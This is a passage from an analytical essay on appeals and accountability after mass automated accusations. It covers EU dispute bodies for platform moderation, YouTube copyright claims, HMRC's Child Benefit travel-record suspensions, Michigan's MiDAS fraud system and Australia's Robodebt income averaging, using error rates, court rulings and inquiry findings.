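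Privacy is a legitimate concern. A deleted video can show people who never agreed to take part in a dispute, and the record behind a suspension may name the users who complained. But the person asking for the review wants the reviewer to see their own material, and a contract can limit who else sees it. YouTube and the Appeals Centre have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content. Yet the Appeals Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two. Privacy may explain the refusals before the agreement, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the Appeals Centre received so little in that period.

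Other obstacles are administrative or technical. Eder and colleagues report that the Austrian dispute body blamed a complicated sign-up process on the platforms' side for hindering cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. The Hungarian body had a dedicated connection to the platform that appeared most often in its disputes, but the connection had technical problems throughout 2025.

### How far platforms comply

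User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, measures what happens after its decisions. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights and the rest for a company that sells moderation software, report its results for 2025. The platform's original decision turned out to be unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review. As with the Appeals Centre, the lower figure is the better guide. When users challenged a restriction and User Rights needed the platform to supply the content, it decided 66% of cases on the basis that information was missing, nearly all of them in the user's favor.

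User Rights reports two measures of success. The first is how often cases ended as it recommended, which was 64.9% overall, close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta. This measure includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform didn't have to change anything. The second is how often users got what they wanted, either through a ruling or because the platform gave in before one. This was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta.

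Neither figure measures only how often companies comply, because the second also counts users who deserved to lose. But unless Meta's users bring far worse cases than TikTok's, the difference must come mostly from how the companies respond. Because the rulings aren't binding, the same ruling can help a user a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the company.

The Appeals Centre has less information about compliance. Hong reported in Courthouse News that Meta had implemented about 100 of the Centre's reversals by August 2025. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the disputes the three civil society organisations brought over posts left up, and it knew of only a handful that platforms had implemented. Platforms rejected the others or didn't respond. In November 2026 the Centre still said it had poor visibility into whether platforms implemented its decisions. The Act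 requires platforms to publish the share of dispute-body decisions they implement, so regulators can compare those figures with the bodies' own records.

Before anyone rules on a dispute, User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decision at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. Some of these reversals may have been attempts to avoid further work, but others probably happened because someone had finally read the user's explanation. If so, the platform's own appeal process should have caught these cases without an outside body.

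HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) describes one of the few tests by outsiders. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, followed 134 internal complaints and 50 proceedings before four dispute bodies between April 2024 and July 2025. It concluded that the Act is at risk of failing to protect users from digital violence. The test was done from the perspective of people who report or suffer from illegal content, so it can't show how the same procedures treat people a platform wrongly accuses.

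### Do the fees reward volume?

Critics can object that certified bodies have an incentive to rule for users, because platforms pay for the procedure, a body earns more when it attracts more disputes, and users can choose among the bodies and will prefer one that rules for them. The incentive would be strongest for default decisions, which take little staff time, if the body charges the full fee for them.

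The Appeals Centre's results don't suggest that it rules for users automatically. When its reviewers saw the evidence, they sided with the platform in 48% of disputes over removed posts and 65% of those over suspensions. But reversal rates wouldn't show whether an appeals body was slightly too generous to users in doubtful cases. A regulator could check by giving a random sample of decided cases to reviewers at another body without telling them the original decision.

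The Appeals Centre also has a financial connection to Meta. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*, it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, a content moderation tribunal that Meta created and funded. Someone could therefore suspect the Centre of bias toward either users or platforms. The low rate of compliance is a more practical problem, since a favorable ruling doesn't help the user if the platform ignores it.

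### Copyright claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with files that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising income. If the uploader disputes the claim and the owner doesn't respond within 30 days, the claim expires.

YouTube's copyright transparency report for the first half of 2021 counted about 722 million Content ID claims. Uploaders disputed roughly 3.7 million of them, or 0.5%, and won about 60% of those disputes. Uploaders won when owners withdrew their claims, but also when owners let them lapse, so some wins, like the Appeals Centre's default decisions, don't show that anyone recognised a mistake. The claim is still lifted in these cases, because YouTube runs the system and does so itself.

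Some of the 99.5% of claims that uploaders didn't dispute may have been wrong. Many uploaders don't dispute a claim because they know they used someone else's song and don't mind losing the income from the video, but others may be afraid to. The copyright owner judges the dispute first and can reject it, and an uploader who then appeals risks a formal removal request and a strike against the channel. An uploader who loses can't go to the Appeals Centre, which does not hear copyright disputes.

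### Bans by AI developers

AI developers also ban users for misuse such as trying to generate malware or abusive images. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported well over a million banned accounts, tens of thousands of appeals and fewer than 2,000 overturned bans.

Only a few per cent of these appeals succeeded, far below the 30% for online platforms in the EU. This could mean that Anthropic's bans are more accurate, that its reviewers are harder to persuade or that more of its appeals come from guilty users. Spammers can open accounts and file appeals in bulk, while an innocent person can often switch to a competitor's chatbot in less time than an appeal would take. The counts don't show which of these explanations is right, and the Appeals Centre doesn't cover AI developers, so there is no second set of decisions to compare with Anthropic's.

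### Meta's binding commitments

In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users effectively challenge its moderation decisions (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to the Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), users could not state why they were appealing or provide supporting evidence. A reviewer could therefore only look again at what the platform already had. Soza Martínez could not have shown that Meta had made a mistake, even if he had known what it was.

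Meta has promised to add a text box for the user's explanation and to accept up to three files as evidence. The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026, in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, that it had made the commitments legally binding and given Meta four months to carry them out. Meta will also let users report illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. That change will probably produce more accusations, including false ones, and so may lead to more appeals.

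The text box and files could help a lot in cases like the Czech photographer's, where the user can point to the rule and to the blurred part of the picture. They will help less when Meta has told the user only that the account broke a policy, without naming it, because the user won't know which files to send. The commitments give the reviewer better evidence but don't determine who the reviewer is.

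Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored tracks online censorship, told netzpolitik.org that she wants Meta to explain who will examine the new evidence and what part automation will play (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). She also wants the Commission to press for clear deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. Her organisation had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them from EU countries. The Commission told netzpolitik.org that closing this part of its investigation did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content, and that it could open new proceedings. In early December, it had no open proceedings about Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures.

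## Records from benefit fraud detection

Unlike the dispute bodies that wait for platforms to send them evidence, benefit offices can investigate every flag themselves, so their records should show how many accusations were correct. The most detailed recent British example comes from HMRC, which compared Child Benefit claims with Home Office travel records and stopped payments to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025. HMRC has since found that about 60% of them were entitled to the money.

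Child Benefit goes to around 6.9 million families. Parents rarely have to confirm that they still qualify before the child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling HMRC can keep receiving the benefit for years.

### The 2024 pilot

HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office flagged 4,262 whose flight records suggested they had been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC dropped 79 of these for reasons such as a government posting abroad, and experienced staff cleared another 527 who still had a job on the UK payroll. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in Britain.

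According to the National Audit Office, HMRC found that 2,245 of the people it suspended (61%) were ineligible. If the 527 payroll cases are included, the share is 54% of the flags it investigated. HMRC had earlier given a higher figure in a November 2025 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which said the pilot found non-compliance in nearly three quarters of enquiries, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025).

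Because the sample was random, the pilot also gives a rough false positive rate. The travel data wrongly flagged 1,938 people, or about 1% of the eligible claimants in the sample. The invented million-account company had the same false positive rate, but only 31% of its flags were correct. HMRC's flags were correct more often mainly because the base rate was higher, with at least 1.1% of the sample ineligible. Nobody checked the claimants without flags, so the pilot can't show how many emigrants the data missed.

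Even this more careful version stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

### What HMRC changed in 2025

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with experienced people from its tax credits work, but they weren't available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and decided that the payroll check was too complicated for them to do at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, staff moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. The National Audit Office reports that no senior official was responsible for approving such changes, and that nobody formally assessed the risks.

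The same workshop approved a longer letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Some emigrants to these countries can keep Child Benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and HMRC wanted enough information to identify them. The new letter had 73 questions over 14 pages, up from 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC believes that most of the people whose benefit it suspended received this version. For other destinations, HMRC requested documents including tickets for the return journey, which someone who never boarded the outward flight wouldn't have.

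The third change was unplanned. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of one, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that some parents got letters about holidays from three years earlier. The longer period also made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

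HMRC told the National Audit Office that a member of staff suspended each payment, so the decisions were not automated. But without the payroll check, staff had little evidence independent of the travel record. When HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check in late October, the check cleared 5,327 people, more than a fifth of those whose payments had been suspended.

HMRC also expanded the rollout faster than mistakes could come to light. It opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks and about 22,000 in the next seven. Claimants had a month to reply, so the deadline for the first large batch, sent in mid-September, fell in mid-October. Around then, HMRC realised something was wrong because calls from claimants were rising, but it opened another 9,800 enquiries in the two weeks from 13 October. Formal complaints about Child Benefit had not risen, so an office that watched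 only complaints would have noticed even later.

### Comparing 54% with 38%

The National Audit Office compared the two stages using every flag that HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check cleared. These were the results in April 2026:

| | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Flags investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
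| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The payroll check accounts for part of the drop from 54% to 38%. Excluding the people it cleared and the undecided cases, the ineligible share was 61% in the pilot and just over 50% in the rollout. But the rollout used a simpler version of the check, which HMRC says was less robust and tended to favour the claimant.

HMRC attributes the lower rate to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, after problems emerged. The National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some people who had moved abroad regained the benefit by telephone, and more than 38% of the flags were correct. But the five-year search could also have lowered the rate, by adding people who had come home long ago without leaving a record. The published figures don't separate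 these effects.

Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. John-Paul Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in a letter of 2 September that 744 of the 826 people flagged and investigated there (90%) were eligible. Many people in Northern Ireland fly home through Dublin and cross the land border by road, which leaves no record of their return.

At a Treasury Committee hearing on 13 January, Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, was asked why the pilot had not revealed this. He suggested that the pilot may have had too few cases from Northern Ireland, probably about 140 (*Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). That seems like enough. At the pilot's overall rate, about 75 of the 140 would have been ineligible. If the flags were as unreliable as in the rollout, HMRC would have found only about 14, and a simple breakdown by region would have shown the problem.

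### From 8% to 39%

HMRC's monthly figures seem to tell two different stories. These are from Marks's September letter, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| End of month | Found eligible | Found ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
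| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July (to the 27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

HMRC ruled against a larger share of claimants over the winter because it had closed the easy cases first, not because the flags had become more accurate. In November it automatically restored payments to people with jobs and accepted explanations by telephone, so nearly everyone whose case closed that month was eligible. Between the end of December and the end of February it closed about 9,500 more cases and ruled against the claimant in nine out of ten.

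Many of those claimants had not answered letters or calls. Marks told the January hearing that 5,600 enquiries were still open for this reason, and that these claimants were therefore "deemed to have left the country". If HMRC later ruled against all 5,600, they would make up about two thirds of the 8,600 ineligible findings it added in January and February.

That estimate is rough because HMRC later corrected the data. At the hearing, Marks said that HMRC had found 17,048 people eligible by the end of December, but the September letter gives 12,800 for the same date, with 10,000 cases open instead of 5,600. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) summarises HMRC's explanation that staff had wrongly included cases they assessed but never opened. The true number of people who didn't reply could be higher or lower than 5,600. Neither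 Marks's letter nor the National Audit Office's report gives the number of people HMRC ruled ineligible only because they didn't reply. Non-response probably explains most of the rise, but nobody outside HMRC can calculate exactly how much.

These rulings are default decisions, like those social media users win when a platform sends no evidence. But a failure to reply is better evidence of guilt here, because HMRC had stopped the payments, written again and given people another four weeks, while newspapers were covering the story. Most parents living in Britain would notice and do something about it, and the payroll check had already cleared many who might not have replied. Still, some eligible parents may not reply because they are ill, have changed address or can't face a 73-question form.

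About 9,100 eligible people were cleared without the payroll check, so most of them must have replied. By a rough calculation, if a tenth of the eligible people who needed to reply never did, HMRC wrongly ruled against about 1,000 families, and the true ineligible share was 35%. If a fifth never replied, the figures are about 2,300 families and 30%. Ineligible people wrongly cleared by telephone would raise the ineligible share again.

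This makes the early figures poor evidence as well. The Detail reported in early 2026 that only 4.3% of the suspended families had been claiming incorrectly. That was the share HMRC had ruled against by 31 December, when thousands of cases were still open, so it was unlikely to be the final result. HMRC's own estimate was no more reliable. The Detail also obtained an internal report from mid-November in which officials still expected about 64% of cases to be ineligible.

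Claimants who had lost their benefit could ask for reconsideration, and by April HMRC had reopened 507 cases. The National Audit Office counts these as undecided, while Marks's letter counts them as ineligible, which is why their ineligible totals for that month differ (9,010 and 9,500). Marks expects the remaining reconsiderations to lower the ineligible share by at most about one percentage point. Reconsiderations are limited evidence about the people who never replied, since someone who missed several letters may miss the one about reconsideration too.

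HMRC has never published a breakdown of what the people it ruled ineligible had done. Dan Tomlinson (2026) says in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, that HMRC doesn't hold one. "Ineligible" therefore covers people who deliberately hid a move, people who forgot to report one and people who never answered HMRC.

### What the suspensions cost eligible families

The National Audit Office said in a press release that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This figure seems to exclude people cleared by the payroll check, whose payments HMRC had also suspended. Including them brings the total to about 14,400.

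Before the rollout, HMRC had assessed that it would place a small additional administrative burden on eligible claimants. HMRC had closed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, so about 1,000 eligible families were still waiting in the new year. It backdated the payments, but couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long families had gone without them on average.

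By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each. When the National Audit Office asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of compensation and complaints. But people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and few would go to that trouble for £63. The number of calls HMRC handled from claimants, more than 22,500, is probably a better sign of how much difficulty the scheme caused.

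### The 2026 redesign

HMRC resumed its enquiries in March 2026, with 50 new ones a week, and the process again starts with a payroll check. Claimants now have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments. If they don't reply, HMRC suspends the payments, writes again and waits another month before making a decision.

HMRC also removed several known sources of error. The Home Office now uses ferry and Channel Tunnel records as well as flight records. HMRC excludes people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the supposed absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four and accepts them online. The first letter has at most 18 questions, although people who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement can still get the long form later. One version of the letter has an option for people who did not travel as planned, which Joan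 would need.

By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks compares this with 39% in the first rollout and says the changes raise the share of correct flags.

The comparison favours the new process because the payroll check now removes people before an enquiry opens. If we exclude the 5,327 people in the first rollout whom the check cleared, the ineligible share of that rollout rises from 39% to about 51%. The new process has therefore not yet done better than the old one with its payroll check restored. It may still do so, because only about one in six of the new cases had closed, and in the first rollout the ineligible cases mostly closed last.

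The redesign's clearer advantage is that an eligible parent who answers the first letter no longer loses any money, however accurate the flags are. HMRC still treats a failure to reply as a reason to end the benefit, but by then the claimant has had two letters and a missed payment.

Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering a longer search period. It promises not to open enquiries about absences that ended before the claim began, and not to investigate people twice for the same absence. A longer period might find more people who left years ago, but it would also bring in more old records that are hard for either side to check.

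### How other benefit checks compare

HMRC told the National Audit Office that its other Child Benefit enquiries find fraud or error in 50% of cases, and that its tax credit enquiries used to find it in around 40%. The 2025 rollout was therefore less unusual than the publicity suggested. HMRC also said that it normally suspended payments immediately in similar, smaller exercises. If the other enquiries did this, about half of the people they suspended were eligible too, but the numbers were too small for anyone to notice. The percentages are only a rough guide, because the National Audit Office doesn't say how these enquiries treat people who fail to reply.

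The Housing Benefit scoring tool's success rate fell even more after its pilot, from 64% to 37% or lower. Non-replies counted as successes there too, so neither scheme's later figure measures only confirmed errors. A department deciding whether to expand a pilot should expect the full scheme to be less accurate, particularly if it plans to use different staff or checks.

### The case for suspending payments first

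Officials had reasons to stop the money before hearing from the claimant. Every week of delay means another payment to someone who may not be entitled to it, and money that has gone abroad can be hard to recover. People also ignore letters, and HMRC gave up on telephone interviews during the pilot because so few claimants took part. According to the internal report that The Detail obtained, a suspension prompts people to get in touch. HMRC could also argue that the alternative, making all 6.9 million families confirm their eligibility regularly, would inconvenience far more people than the 0.3% it suspended.

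The strongest evidence for acting quickly comes from the United States. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, cites an estimate by the Government Accountability Office, the federal spending watchdog, that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid out. Criminal groups stole people's identities, used bots to file claims in several states and set up fake government websites to collect personal details. If an office writes to such a claimant and waits a month for a reply, it will probably receive none and lose the money paid out in that month.

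The base rate of fraud was also much higher than in Child Benefit. If 15% of claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of genuine claims, about three in four flagged claims will be fraudulent. This is only an illustration, since the 15% is a share of the money, not of the claims. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the loss faster suspensions would have prevented, or how many genuine claimants they would have left without money after losing their jobs. Gilman thinks action against organised fraud is necessary but expects unchecked detection systems to catch growing numbers of eligible people.

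Delay costs much less in Child Benefit. At 2026–27 rates, a family gets £27.05 a week for one child and £44.95 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible families for one more month would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, or about 2% to 3% of the £60 million that HMRC says the first rollout saved. About 14,400 eligible families also lost payments, roughly one and a half for every ineligible family. The extra month would have given them a chance to answer before they lost any money.

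HMRC also doesn't need to suspend people's payments on the first day to prompt them to reply. Under the redesigned process, it suspends payments after a letter goes unanswered. This still puts pressure on people who ignore their post, while those who open it can keep their payments.

American offices faced a different problem because many of the false claims were new applications. An office can hold a first payment while it checks that the applicant is a real person, and a genuine applicant can often resolve the check with an identity document. Parents accused of living abroad, by contrast, have to show where they have been for months or years, and they may already depend on the payment while they gather the evidence.

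## Public inquiries and lawsuits over mass false accusations

HMRC stopped its Child Benefit suspensions about three months after the rollout began. Michigan made false accusations for almost two years, Australia for more than four and the Netherlands for most of a decade. The accused could appeal in all three places, and some did. Court rulings and public inquiries explain what the reviewers saw and why the mistakes continued.

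### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. It didn't use machine learning. It followed *logic trees*, fixed rules that the agency had chosen. A ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), sets out the process:

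1. MiDAS found a mismatch between a claim and an employer's records, such as wages for a period when the claimant was receiving benefits.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper.
3. If the claimant didn't reply in time, it found that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.
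4. It demanded the overpayment back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, it took their tax refunds. The agency could then take part of their wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to assess it. Claimants who didn't answer the questionnaire were therefore found to have committed fraud by default, even though nobody had examined their intent.

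Failure to answer the questionnaire was also weak evidence of fraud, because some claims had ended long before it went out. Patti Jo Cahoo last received benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to look there. A year later, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty.

Kristen Mendyk had moved house, and several of the agency's letters came back as undeliverable. The agency took almost $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She accepted that she had misreported her earnings but said it was an honest mistake. During her bankruptcy she signed a settlement admitting fraud, so it is unclear even from the final record whether she was innocent.

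The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended that an examiner review MiDAS's decisions, but the agency let MiDAS make many of them alone. Under the consultants' plan, an examiner who disagreed with MiDAS would have needed a manager's approval, which might have discouraged examiners from clearing people. Workers in the emissions experiment similarly rejected fewer figures when rejecting one took extra typing.

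### Where the 93% error figure comes from

MiDAS is best known for a 93% error rate. The figure comes from the state's own review of cases that the computer had decided alone, although Gilman attributes it to an audit. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases and overturned the fraud finding in 20,965.

The full review produced a lower figure. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed:

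| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the 40,195 cases include all of the earlier 22,427, the state reversed about 74% of the rest, a smaller share than in the first batch, so 93% overstates the error rate for the whole period.

A person could still owe money after a reversal. In most reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The distinction mattered to someone like Cahoo, because the penalty made up 80% of her bill.

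Fraud findings were wrong 85% of the time without an investigator and 44% of the time with one, which is rare evidence about human review of real accusations. The odds that a finding was correct were therefore 15 to 85 without an investigator and 56 to 44 with one. If both groups started with the same mix of correct and wrong flags, and nearly all flags became findings when no investigator was involved, investigators were about seven times as likely to uphold a correct flag as a wrong one. This is not far below the ninefold ratio for the independent reviewer in the million-account example.

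But the agency didn't choose cases for investigators at random. It may have sent them the cases with stronger evidence of fraud, which would produce a gap even if the investigators didn't improve accuracy. The officials who later reviewed the cases may also have been more reluctant to overrule a colleague than a computer. The state still reversed about 9,900 fraud findings that had involved an investigator.

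Many investigators seem to have made the same mistakes as the computer. The court noted that staff could decide cases using the same logic trees. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a whole quarter. Such averaging appears in Khadija Cole's notice, which listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. An investigator who relied on such figures had no independent evidence that she had worked in any particular week.

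In another 15% of the reversals, staff contacted the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the later review considered information that had reached the agency after the decision. Calling claimants before deciding could have prevented some of these mistakes.

The 44% may still be too high, because some reversals were default decisions in the claimant's favour. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't.

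### What Michigan's judges saw

According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the state auditor found that administrative judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. They had reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the other 92%.

By April 2015 more than 26,000 appeals of all kinds were waiting for a judge. That August the agency said it was taking back 8,500 cases for its own staff to check. FOX 17 (2015) reported that staff had upheld 582 of the first 7,328 accusations, or 8%, about the same share as the judges had upheld.

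The agency could have learned from the judges' results that the whole scheme was badly flawed. If innocent people were ten times as likely to appeal as guilty ones, and the judges were right whenever they declined to uphold a finding, then their declining to uphold 92% of appealed findings would imply that about 53% of all the fraud findings were wrong. The later review of people who hadn't appealed reversed 70% of the findings against them.

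Appeals corrected few of these mistakes because few people appealed. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases from the MiDAS period, while the agency later reversed about 44,100 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, only about a tenth of the wrong findings would have been corrected that way.

Successful appeals also left the logic trees unchanged. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, testified that he had unsuccessfully recommended against the fraud rules. According to the same court's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 because staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. When a federal official wrote the next month that an automated system may not decide fraud cases, Moffett-Massey replied that the regulations contained no such limit.

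### Compensation and immunity in Michigan

In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement to stop collecting the debts until staff had reviewed each case, the Associated Press reported that month. By August the state was refunding more than $20.8 million.

People who wanted damages as well had to wait much longer. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to sue the state for violating their due process rights. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022), the vote was 4–3, and the ruling applies only where state law provides no other remedy. The state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) reports that the settlement received final approval in January 2024.

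Most of the accused got nothing from the settlement. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* explains that a 2019 ruling excluded anyone whose money the state first took before 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people eligible, of whom 3,206 filed claims. The agency originally estimated that MiDAS's automatic fraud findings affected at least 40,000 people.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals court granted the officials in charge, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, immunity from personal liability because they had not violated any clearly established law. Few people had used the appeals process, but its existence helped protect the officials, because the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed at several levels before the state took any money. The court didn't decide whether the notices were constitutional. Claims against CSG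 and FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS, were still pending.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged wages, but over a whole year. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply better ones, the department could divide the annual income by 26 and assume the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

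Take a simplified benefit that pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Maya, an invented student, claims it for half a year while she earns nothing. She then stops claiming and starts a job:

| | Real earnings per fortnight | Averaged earnings | Benefit she received | Benefit due on the averaged figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$550 | A$100 |
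| Last 13 fortnights | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | No claim |

Maya was entitled to the full A$7,150 she received, but averaging gives her a debt of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total.

In general, let B(y) be the benefit due to someone who earns y in a fortnight, and let ȳ be their average earnings over the year. If someone reported everything correctly, the false debt is the sum of

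B(y) − B(ȳ)

over all the fortnights in which they claimed. It is zero if their earnings never change. But ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* describes government data in which almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones. Since people usually claim when they are earning little, their average for the year tends to be too high for the fortnights that matter.

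Even someone who claims benefits all year can get a false debt. If Maya earned A$0 and A$1,400 in alternate fortnights and reported both, she would correctly receive A$550 in the fortnights she earned nothing and no payment in the others, or A$7,150 over the year. If her income is averaged to A$700 a fortnight, her entitlement is calculated as only A$6,500, which creates a debt of A$650.

Averaging was unfair to innocent people and also bad at finding guilty ones, because it can miss a real overpayment. A person who hid A$2,000 of earnings in one fortnight and earned nothing else would average A$77 a fortnight over the year, too little to affect the benefit. Peter Whiteford wrote an expert report for the public inquiry. In his article for The Conversation, *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, he argues that the method was also completely inconsistent with welfare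 policy since the 1980s.

The scheme reversed the burden of proof by treating the averaged figure as correct until the person disproved it. Maya might have needed payslips from several years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed. The department could have used its legal powers to ask employers for the records, but it left this to people who had no such powers. Without the payslips, the department should have treated the debt as unproved, because an annual total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

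### Why tribunal rulings didn't stop Robodebt

Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that the department couldn't base a debt on averaging, and other members also ruled against such debts. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the inquiry, told parliament in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging from 2016. Shorten had political reasons to blame the previous government, but the inquiry also criticised that government's handling of the rulings.

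When the tribunal ruled against a debt, the department could cancel it and keep using averaging for everyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal didn't normally publish first-level rulings on benefits. An appeal to its second level would have made the dispute public, but the department didn't bring one. People with similar debts therefore couldn't read the rulings that would have helped them.

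The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). An organisation that fights many similar cases can concede one when it expects a ruling that would harm it in others. Someone like Maya has only one case and sensibly accepts the win. Conceding to her would cost the department A$5,850, while losing in public would put every debt calculated by averaging at risk. The government had used averaging to claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

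The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated the scheme in 2017 but didn't stop it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, and the inquiry found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about the legal position. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone on 19 November 2019, according to the Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report*. The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court that month.

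APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) describes a class action settlement, a decision to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and an apology from the prime minister, all in 2020. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. In September 2025, after the inquiry had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

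The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments track important tribunal rulings and alert senior officials to them. It also called for significant first-level rulings to be published, and for debt recovery to pause while a person disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts 56 recommendations fully or in principle. It does not accept the Commission's further call to repeal the exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information requests.

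Holding individuals responsible took longer. In 2024, a public service investigation found that twelve current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first refused to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its report on the six, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), came out in March 2026, more than six years after the government stopped the averaging.

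### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

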